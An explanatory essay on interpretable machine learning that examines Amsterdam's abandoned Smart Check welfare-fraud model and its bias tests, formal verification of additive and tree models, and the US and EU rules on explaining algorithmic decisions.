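Amsterdam began designing its welfare model in 2019. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, and the scandal led the national government to resign in 2021. The city wanted to show that it could do better. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project using documents and interviews that three news organizations gathered.

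When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

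The model, Smart Check, was an EBM that turned 15 inputs into a risk score and sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The inputs included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with inputs such as postal codes that might reveal a person's ethnic group.

The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory committee of welfare recipients and advocates, and dropped several inputs, including age, because of its objections. But the council wanted the whole project stopped. It wrote in March 2022 that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Being able to read the model did not answer that objection, which was about whether the city should score people at all.

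### Labels from past investigations

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether city staff would judge a case "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this judgment was subjective. If caseworkers had been harsher with some groups, the training labels would be biased, and the model would learn that harshness as if it were a fact about those groups.

An additive model does not solve this problem. A rising curve for the number of addresses would look the same whether people with many addresses made more mistakes in their applications or staff were more suspicious of them. The model would also have no curve for nationality, although its other inputs together could carry some of the same information.

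The training data also contained far too many suspicious cases. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, explains in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that over half the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that exactly half the training cases had the label, that 7% of real applications deserve it, and that the two sets of people are otherwise alike. Then the log-odds of every real applicant should be lower by

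$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}-\log\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 2.59$$

A score of 0.56 corresponds to log-odds of 0.24. Subtracting 2.59 gives −2.35, so under these assumptions the city was investigating people who had about a 9% chance of warranting it. A 56% chance would have required a threshold of about 0.94.

In an additive model, the correction changes only the intercept, so an expert could study all 15 curves without noticing the problem. Finding it requires a number from outside the model, the share of real applications that deserve investigation.

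### The first bias test

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It then compared groups. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
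| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The direction can change because staff considered a different share of each group worth investigating. The figures imply that this share was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When such rates differ, an imperfect model cannot give both groups equal results on every measure.

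The city had chosen the second row as its standard because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of mistaken investigations. By that standard, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

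The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found a different pattern, in which they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few organizations test the people a model will replace, but without this comparison the city could not have known whether the model was an improvement.

All these counts can show that groups are treated differently, but their accuracy depends on city staff's judgments of which flags were wrong. If the staff shared the caseworkers' prejudices, a biased model could pass the test.

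### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled. Counting each labelled Western case as 1.25 and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Swapping these weights for the unlabelled cases brings their totals to 50 as well. Nationality and the label are then unrelated in the weighted records, so using other inputs as stand-ins for nationality improves the model's predictions much less.

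The reweighting seemed to work. In the old applications, Western and non-Western applicants now had nearly equal shares of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But other gaps remained or grew. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting made that worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of two large groups could hide unequal treatment of smaller ones, such as migrant women.

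From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the model on all incoming welfare applications, nearly 1,600 in total. The model now flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be justified as theirs. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

The wrong threshold explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports could not establish the cause, although the city had disclosed several versions of the model and all the curves were visible. Chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher would mean about 98 women, and a gap of that size would arise by luck about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely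 to wrongly flag men and women. If the real counts were similar, the earlier result that seemed to show equal treatment was uncertain too. The pilot's pattern also matches the caseworkers' own bias, which could mean that the staff who checked the flags judged women and Dutch applicants differently, but nobody has tested this.

The project team wanted about another year to refine the model. Its manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the team could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers went back to screening applications by hand, although the city had just measured biases in that process too.

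### How people found the faults

These are the main faults in both systems and what people needed to find them:

| Fault | Who found it and how | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Liver score undervalues young patients | A patient group thought through the five-year cap | The definition of the score |
| Cancer seems to lengthen survival | Clinicians compared simulated patients | A working copy of the formulas |
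| Smart Check wrongly flags more migrants | The city counted wrong flags by group | Reinvestigated applications |
| In the pilot, it wrongly flags more women and Dutch people | The city repeated the count | Results from live use |
| Smart Check wrongly flags more parents | Journalists asked for a count the city had not made | Access to the city's results |

The same people could have found all these faults in an opaque model if its owner had been equally open. The patient group needed only a sentence about what the score predicts. The clinicians needed to run the formulas, and the city needed to know whom the model had flagged and whether the flags were justified.

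Testing a model on simulated patients and counting its outcomes by group reveal different kinds of fault. Simulation needs no new data and can be done before anyone is harmed, but it exposes only results that someone already knows are wrong, such as a prediction that cancer prolongs life. Simulated applicants could not have shown that the welfare model was unfair to women, because gender was not an input and the unfairness depended on who was applying. Counting outcomes by group can reveal this, but it requires real cases, and the pilot wrongly flagged real people.

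Outsiders could examine Amsterdam's model because the city cooperated to an unusual degree. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The tests covered eight demographic splits at three stages of the project, before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as its reporters know.

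The journalists had to trust that the city had run the tests honestly, although they saw no sign that it hadn't. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results, including how it had split its data for training and testing. Still, the tests revealed the bias against parents, which the city's documents had not mentioned. The city later said that it had never checked whether applicants had children.

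Readability did help in smaller ways. The agency could switch off one weight in the liver score, and researchers could trace the cancer fault to the two separate sets of regressions after the simulation showed where to look. In Amsterdam, journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and see how each answer affected the score. These examples partly support the argument that readable models make failures easier to diagnose, but the unexplained reversal in the pilot shows that a cause can lie outside the model.

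Public documentation of a model can also be misleading. Amsterdam published Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms, so that anyone could look up what it did. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, now marks the model as out of use. But the version last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the pilot, still describes the algorithm as transparent and explainable, and states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do.

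## What can be proved about a readable model

The clinicians who found the cancer fault in the UK liver score invented patients and ran them through the formulas. This method can miss the worst case because nobody can invent every patient. For some kinds of model, a computer can find the worst case with certainty, and Wei and colleagues base their argument for interpretable models on this. Varshney, a co-author, had earlier called such models inherently safe design, and in this paper he and his colleagues try to turn that judgment into something people can calculate.

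### The largest disagreement with a trusted model

Wei and colleagues worry most about grossly unexpected outputs for cases that the training data hardly covered. To look for them, they compare the new model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already consider safe. They then search a certification set $\mathcal{C}$, which should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, for the case on which the two models disagree most:

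$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the size of a disagreement, such as the difference between two predicted probabilities. The result is the maximum deviation.

The reference might be a score that doctors have used for decades, such as the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk, or a small decision tree that engineers have checked against what they know about a factory process. It can also be an older version of the same model. In the United States, the maker of an updated medical device can sometimes avoid a new approval by showing that the update is close enough to the approved version, and Wei and colleagues suggest using a small maximum deviation as evidence of this.

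The certification set includes cases regardless of how likely they are. It should include a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, although such a case would have almost no weight in an average over test patients. It can also include people missing from the training data, such as women if the developers trained the model only on men.

### Why an additive model is easy to check

Suppose a hospital wants to replace one additive model with another that has the same intercept, and both add up log-odds. Subtracting the old curve for each input from the new one leaves a single difference curve $d_j$ per input. If any value of one input can occur together with any value of the others, then

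$$\max_{x}\sum_j d_j(x_j)=\sum_j \max_{x_j} d_j(x_j)$$

and the same holds for the minimum. The computer therefore finds the highest and lowest point of each curve separately and adds them up. Here is an invented example with three inputs:

| Input | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Blood pressure | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Heart rate | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | −0.9 | +1.5 |

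When the hospital switches models, no patient's log-odds can rise by more than 1.5 or fall by more than 0.9. A patient whose risk the old model put at 20% will get a figure between about 9% and 53% from the new one. The hospital also learns which ages, blood pressures and heart rates produce the largest rise and fall, so a doctor can look at patients with those values first.

Adding the minimums of an additive model's curves gives its lowest possible output, and adding the maximums gives its highest. For three curves with 100 steps each, this takes 300 evaluations, whereas trying every combination would take a million. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so 40 inputs take 4,000 evaluations instead of $10^{80}$. These limits are exact, and they hold even when the data don't determine which set of curves is right, because they concern only the total.

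Decision trees are easy to check for a different reason. Everyone who reaches the same leaf (endpoint) of a tree gets the same prediction. To compare two trees, a computer only has to check the pairs of leaves that overlap, so a tree with 8 leaves and one with 10 need at most 80 comparisons. If the new model is additive and the reference is a tree, the computer finds the additive model's highest and lowest totals within each leaf.

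The input-by-input method does not work for models with pair terms, and Wei and colleagues switched these off in the EBMs they tested. An input that appears in two pair terms must have the same value in both. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two terms share an input that is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the terms contribute −2 and +3, and when it is 1, they contribute +3 and −2, so the total is always 1. Adding the lowest value of each term gives −4, which no case can reach. The −4 is still a valid lower limit, but limits that loose may be of little use.

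### What the search found

Wei and colleagues tried the method on US census data about who earns more than $50,000, comparing a new model, an EBM, with a reference tree of eight leaves. As they widened the search, the largest disagreements came to be among people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the EBM's curve has an odd dip. The dip is probably an accident of the data, because people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. The search found the dip without anyone having to study the other curves.

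Wei and colleagues limited the search to cases within a certain distance of real records, measured in standard deviations for numerical inputs, and the result depended on that distance. Up to a distance of 0.6, the worst cases had capital losses close to zero, and the search reached the dip only at 0.8. With a distance of zero, the search is an ordinary comparison on test cases and would have missed the dip.

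Their other main example uses 2018 US mortgage applications. The reference tree predicts a low chance of approval for anyone whose debt payments exceed 52% of income. The EBM, which predicts approvals more accurately overall, gives some of these applicants a much higher chance because they requested preapproval. Wei and colleagues think an expert might prefer the tree's prediction here, since requesting preapproval does not make heavy debts easier to repay.

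In the opposite direction, the tree gives a 65% chance to everyone in one broad group. The EBM gives a much lower chance to applicants in that group with incomes of $28,500 or below who wanted to borrow slightly more than the house was worth. An expert might well prefer the EBM's answer. A large deviation can therefore be an improvement, and Wei and colleagues advise against simply choosing the model with the smallest deviation. The experts in these examples are hypothetical, so the study shows that the search finds cases worth discussing, but not that lenders would resolve them correctly.

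### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee's value depends on the reference. All three readable pneumonia models shared the asthma fault, so comparing any two of them would have shown little disagreement about it. If doctors had written the reference from clinical knowledge, with asthma as a danger, the comparison would probably have exposed the fault. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could pick a reference that hides its model's problems.

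Checking inputs separately also means that the certification set includes impossible combinations. In the census example, the worst cases included a female husband, though this detail contributed little to the disagreement. It is often unclear which combinations are impossible. For example, the invented thermometer models A and C agree on every patient in the records, but differ by up to 3.6 in log-odds if each reading can range independently from 35°C to 41°C. That difference matters only if one of the thermometers might fail.

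Wei and colleagues accept the risk that their figures are too pessimistic because harmful outputs often come from cases that nobody anticipated. A hospital that gets a large figure will still have to work out whether a real patient could produce it.

This kind of comparison can be useful even without a trusted reference, if two parts of one system ought to agree. The UK liver score has separate waiting-list regressions for patients with and without cancer. For any fixed length of time, such as one year, each regression's risk on a logarithmic scale is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics plus a constant, so their difference is too. In the simplified formulas given earlier, the difference is $-0.6+0.04s$, which is largest for the sickest patients. Before the scheme began, a computer could have found the patient for whom cancer looked most protective.

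### Rules a model must obey

Experts can also write down a rule and check whether a model ever breaks it. A common rule is monotonicity, which means that the prediction never falls when a certain input rises and everything else stays the same. In an additive model without pair terms, anyone can check this by seeing whether the curve for that input ever goes down.

Pair terms make this harder to see but not to calculate. Suppose a model predicts earthquake damage and its shaking curve rises by 0.20 between two levels of shaking. Over the same step, the heat map for shaking and distance falls by up to 0.15, and the one for shaking and slope falls by up to 0.10. At a site where both falls are largest, the prediction drops by 0.05, even though the curve rises by more than either heat map falls. To check whether more shaking ever lowers the prediction, a computer adds the curve's change and the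 lowest change in each heat map at every step.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked four such rules on models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each model uses the depth of the groundwater, the slope of the ground, the strength of the shaking, and the distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. The first rule is that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The second is that the model must predict no sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 meters. The third requires the same prediction where the site is more than 2.5 kilometers from a free face and the shaking is weak. The fourth applies the third rule to flat ground only.

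Kumar turned each model into a logical formula and gave it to a solver, a program that either finds a case that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 82.5% | None |
| XGBoost with monotonic constraints | 69.3% | Shaking, but not the distance rules |
| EBM | 80.1% | None |
| EBM with all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | All except groundwater |

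The readable model broke as many rules as the opaque one. Kumar reports that an earlier team saw a dip in an EBM's shaking curve and replaced that part of the curve, which lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Nobody could find the distance faults by looking at a curve, because they depend on several terms together. Ordinary testing would not have found them either, since only four of the 7,291 sites were far from a free face and had weak shaking.

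Monotonic constraints are a standard option in both kinds of software, but they fix only the direction of an effect. A model whose predicted risk always falls as groundwater gets deeper can still predict sliding at 5.01 meters if the other inputs push the total high enough. The constraints also reduced accuracy here. The fully constrained EBM was only about nine percentage points more accurate than always predicting "no sliding," which would be right for the 58% of sites that did not slide. None of the 33 versions Kumar built both satisfied every rule and was more than 80% accurate.

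A model can satisfy the rules and still be wrong, as Kumar acknowledges. The thresholds are also specific to Christchurch, so engineers elsewhere would have to choose their own.

### Explaining a single prediction

People affected by a decision usually want to know which facts determined it. A set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever the other facts are. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue that people cannot reliably find the smallest such set by reading even a simple model.

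Someone can read a model's rules correctly and still cite an irrelevant feature to explain a prediction. Rudin's rule list for predicting arrest, for example, predicts no arrest for a woman with no prior offenses, whatever her age. Someone reading down the list for a 19-year-old might still cite her age, saying that she avoided the first rule because she is a woman, the second because she is not aged 21 to 23, and the third because she has no prior offenses.

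Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how many conditions were redundant in the explanations given by trees and rule lists that standard software had learned from public datasets. On the datasets with the most redundancy, an average of about 60% of the conditions in a tree's explanations were redundant, and about half of those in a rule list's. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were redundant.

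Redundancy weakens the case for interpretable models less than the paper's title suggests, because a redundant explanation is still true. It matters more when people act on the explanation, for example by trying to change a fact that doesn't affect the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that deciding whether any change to the inputs would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long list, though a list of three rules is easy to check. Their software checked explanations in a small fraction of a second, and they consider this speed a good reason to use such models.

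Additive models allow a shortcut for finding which inputs are sufficient to guarantee a prediction. The computer ranks the inputs by how much each could change the log-odds, then holds them fixed one by one, starting with the largest, until the rest can't reverse the prediction. Suppose a patient's log-odds are 1.0 above the threshold for a positive prediction, and changing age, blood pressure or heart rate could lower them by at most 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 respectively. If age stays fixed, the other two can lower the log-odds by at most 0.9, so age alone is sufficient.

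*Additive Models Explained* proves that this is fast when each input has a short list of possible values. When inputs vary continuously, it is still fast for smooth curves made of simple polynomials. But for curves made of neural networks, even checking whether a given set of facts is sufficient is as hard, in the worst case, as for an ordinary neural network, because it requires finding the lowest point of a complicated curve.

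*Additive Models Explained* gives the same result for EBMs. This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that the computation required grows only with the number of steps in each curve. The conflict probably matters little in practice, because a computer can read every entry in a finished EBM's lookup tables. The paper recommends dividing inputs into bands for this reason.

Some questions remain hard to answer even when each input has a short list of possible values, such as what share of all possible patients with a certain age and blood pressure would get the same prediction. Rounding the model's coefficients makes this manageable, which is an advantage of scoring systems with small whole-number points.

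Plotting a curve does not prove that an explanation based on it is correct. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) built explanations for two credit datasets from 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve. A verification program confirmed that the facts in these explanations were sufficient in only 31% of cases on one dataset and 25% on the other, because the curves had peaks and dips between the points. Proved explanations used four to six inputs on average and took about two minutes each on the first dataset and five on the second.

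Refaeli and colleagues extended this work to models whose terms combine several inputs. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard for these models as for any neural network, even with a fixed limit on the number of inputs per term. The problem becomes manageable again if the terms overlap little or if people accept somewhat longer explanations. Pair terms make additive models competitive on data such as the bicycle rentals, so the most accurate additive models may also be the hardest to explain with a guarantee.

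### Proofs about opaque models

Kumar's solver checked the opaque XGBoost model as conclusively as the EBM, because boosted trees divide the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and give the same output throughout each box. The number of boxes can be very large, but programs can rule out many of them at once. Kumar cites a method that handles ensembles of 800 trees.

Wei and colleagues also applied their search to random forests. Within a two-hour limit, it sometimes gave only upper and lower bounds on the maximum deviation. The upper bound was still informative, and on the census data it fell as the forest grew, possibly because averaging over more trees makes the output smoother.

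Proofs are harder for neural networks, but possible for small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined prototype networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 internal units. Among other things, the team proved that one of the outputs stays within a limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Because the networks had so few inputs and the rules about what would be dangerous were so clear, the team could prove some safety properties without reading the networks.

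Bassan and colleagues say that such verification does not yet scale to the most advanced networks. Most tests of these methods have also covered only small changes around known cases, typically up to a tenth of an input's normalized scale, and compared one network with a fixed value rather than with another model. Proofs about additive models and trees therefore still take less computation and can cover a wider range of cases, though this advantage is likely to shrink as verification programs improve.

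This advantage comes from the model's structure, not from anyone's ability to read it. An additive model with 300 obscurely named inputs is nearly useless to a doctor, but a computer can quickly find its highest and lowest outputs. Post-hoc explanations don't offer this advantage. Wei and colleagues point out that proving limits for a simple imitation of an opaque model would help only if someone could also prove a limit on how much the imitation's outputs differ from the original's. They know of no explanation method that guarantees such a limit.

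Readability is more useful for deciding what to prove and repairing what fails. When a solver finds a site where the model breaks a rule, it returns the site's four input values without explaining the failure. Kumar used SHAP, a post-hoc method, to explain such cases and found that it could rank the responsible input last. In an additive model, the developer can read each term's exact contribution and see which term to change.

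A solver checks only the properties that someone has thought to specify. The pneumonia researchers could have used one to confirm that predicted risk never fell with age, and the networks might have passed. To test whether asthma lowered the predicted risk, they would first have had to suspect that it did. They suspected it because a program had printed that rule in readable form.

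## What regulators ask of interpretability

Several laws already require companies or public bodies to explain a model's output, and one American law exempts some medical software from regulation partly because doctors can review its advice. None of the rules below requires an inherently interpretable model. They differ in who receives the explanation and in whether anyone must also show that the model is right.

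| Rule | What someone must explain | To whom | Separate evidence of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | The basis of each recommendation | The doctor | Developers describe their tests to doctors, but no regulator reviews them |
| US credit law | The main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | No |
| US guidance on bank models | Why the model's design is sound | The bank's own reviewers | Yes, but the guidance is voluntary |
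| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret and use the output | The organization using the system | Yes, under Article 15 |
| EU aviation guidance | How the system reaches its results | Crews, controllers, engineers and investigators | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision | The person affected | Not under this article |
| EU data protection law | How the system used the person's data | The person affected | Not as part of this right |

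### Medical advice that a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that people use to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
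- It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, instead of relying primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance that does not bind developers. It issued the first final version in September 2022 and the current one in January 2026 (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). It released that version on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

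The current FDA guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers meet the condition about independent review by telling doctors which patients the software is for, what inputs it uses and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. Developers should also describe their data and validation results so that doctors can judge whether the software suits their patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

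In one FDA example, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up and independence of the training and test data, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

This test measures disclosure more than readability. A neural network could pass if its developer supplied all of this information, since nobody has to be able to follow the calculation. A readable model can also fail because of its input. The 2HELPS2B seizure score is easy to add up, and a calculator for it could work from a neurologist's written findings. But if software detected the same patterns in the EEG itself, the FDA would treat it as a device because it would be analyzing a signal.

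The test measures safety even less directly. The additive pneumonia model uses ordinary medical records, doctors can see every term, and its test results were good, so it could meet the review condition while still having the asthma fault. (The FDA might still consider the decision to send a patient home time-critical, which would disqualify the model for an unrelated reason.) Developers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective, so patients depend on the doctor who reads the explanation.

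The experiments on over-reliance suggest that this is weak protection, though none of them tested doctors with inherently interpretable models. The FDA calls the problem automation bias and expects more of it in urgent situations. It holds that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the review condition because doctors would not have time for a review. But many people in the experiments followed wrong advice even though none of them faced an emergency. The FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases", so a developer can often claim the exemption without showing that any doctor has caught an error.

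The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Much of the software it covers provides reference information, such as the guideline for a diagnosis or a warning that two drugs interact. Reviewing every such tool would be expensive and would probably protect few patients.

That defense is weaker for learned risk scores, which the 2026 revision made easier to sell without review. The FDA still considers a single specific output, rather than a list of options, a reason to treat software as a device. But it now says it does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same software predicted events in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. *5 Key Takeaways from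 FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, criticizes the FDA for not specifying which decisions count as time-critical.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons from the lender. Regulation B, its implementing rule, rules out answers such as "you did not reach the required score". In 2022 Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that this duty applies even when lenders use an algorithm they do not understand. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) quote this statement in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* and conclude that the reasons must match the model's actual reasoning completely.

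The official commentary on Regulation B asks for less. Lenders have to name factors that their system actually scored, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They can also choose how to pick the main reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

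| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely approved | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 30 | 33 |

The applicant loses the most points on income (15) when compared with people who barely passed, but on credit history (20) when compared with all applicants. Both statements are true of the scoring system, and the lender could give either as the main reason.

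A lender with a scoring system or an additive model can calculate these shortfalls exactly, but one with an opaque model must estimate them with a post-hoc method. The duty therefore makes readable models convenient but not compulsory. It does not require anyone to show that the reasons are good. A lender using the logistic regression in Alcarva's lending study could have given an accurate reason for every refusal, even though the model's approval rates were unequal.

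Banks and their supervisors are mostly responsible for checking whether a credit model works. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). To validate a model under the new guidance, reviewers assess whether its design is sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. Interpretability comes up only under design, where "interpretability measures" are one option alongside comparing the model with other models, so reviewers still have to compare an interpretable model's outputs with real outcomes.

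The agencies regard complexity as a source of risk, which slightly favors simple models. They also warn that an accurate model can be risky if someone misuses it.

This is close to the third position, except that the agencies do not require readability. But banks that ignore the guidance face no supervisory criticism for doing so, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the bank loses only the profit on one loan, so this definition gives little weight to the harm to the borrower.

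In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits and many medical devices. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The Act does not specify how interpretable a system must be, and an opaque model with good instructions might comply. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy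 and robustness, so a provider cannot use interpretability to make up for inadequate accuracy.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The legislators cite delays in preparing technical standards.

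Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that started using a welfare model in 2026 would therefore have up to four years to comply, while a bank that never redesigned its credit model might never have to. The Commission can also relax these requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers.

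Most of the Act does not apply to aircraft. The July amendments instead require new EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had already set out its own approach in a non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning, and in November 2025 it proposed turning this approach into formal specifications.

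The agency sets separate objectives for explainability and for learning assurance, which is evidence that training has produced a model that performs as required. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, measure how well the model handles new data, and test it again on the flight hardware. Proofs like those about the drone collision networks would fit under learning assurance.

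Explainability means giving people understandable and reliable information, when they need it, about how a system produces its results. Pilots and air traffic controllers need this information during a flight, while engineers and accident investigators need it before or after it.

Suppose a camera system locates the runway and draws a box around it on the pilot's display. The box lets the pilot see what the system has detected, but developers can learn how often it mistakes a taxiway for the runway in heavy rain only by testing many approaches. Even if the error rate is low, the pilot cannot tell from it whether the system has picked the taxiway today. The agency also accepts that it may not be possible to explain some models fully, and asks developers to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

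### Explanations for the person affected

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, if an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use such systems, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision.

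The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low.

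The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

On this reading, the weights of a readable model are not an explanation by themselves. A list of the variables and weights in the UK liver score would probably fail the Court's test, while the web calculator that Sarah Meredith found would come closer to passing. But a company can answer what-if questions about an opaque model too, so the ruling gives interpretable models no clear advantage. The explanation helps the customer check her data and contest the decision, but it does not show that people with similar data tend to miss payments.

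The ruling also prevents a company from refusing an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

### Interpretable but secret

A model can be interpretable without being public, and Rudin suspects that COMPAS is one such model. Amsterdam opened its welfare model to outsiders, but lenders usually want to keep their models secret because a competitor could copy a published one. Explanations make models harder to keep secret. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was below $5,000, the applicant learns how the model treats everyone with an income that low. A competitor could send in many invented applications and use the answers to train a copy. Researchers call this model extraction.

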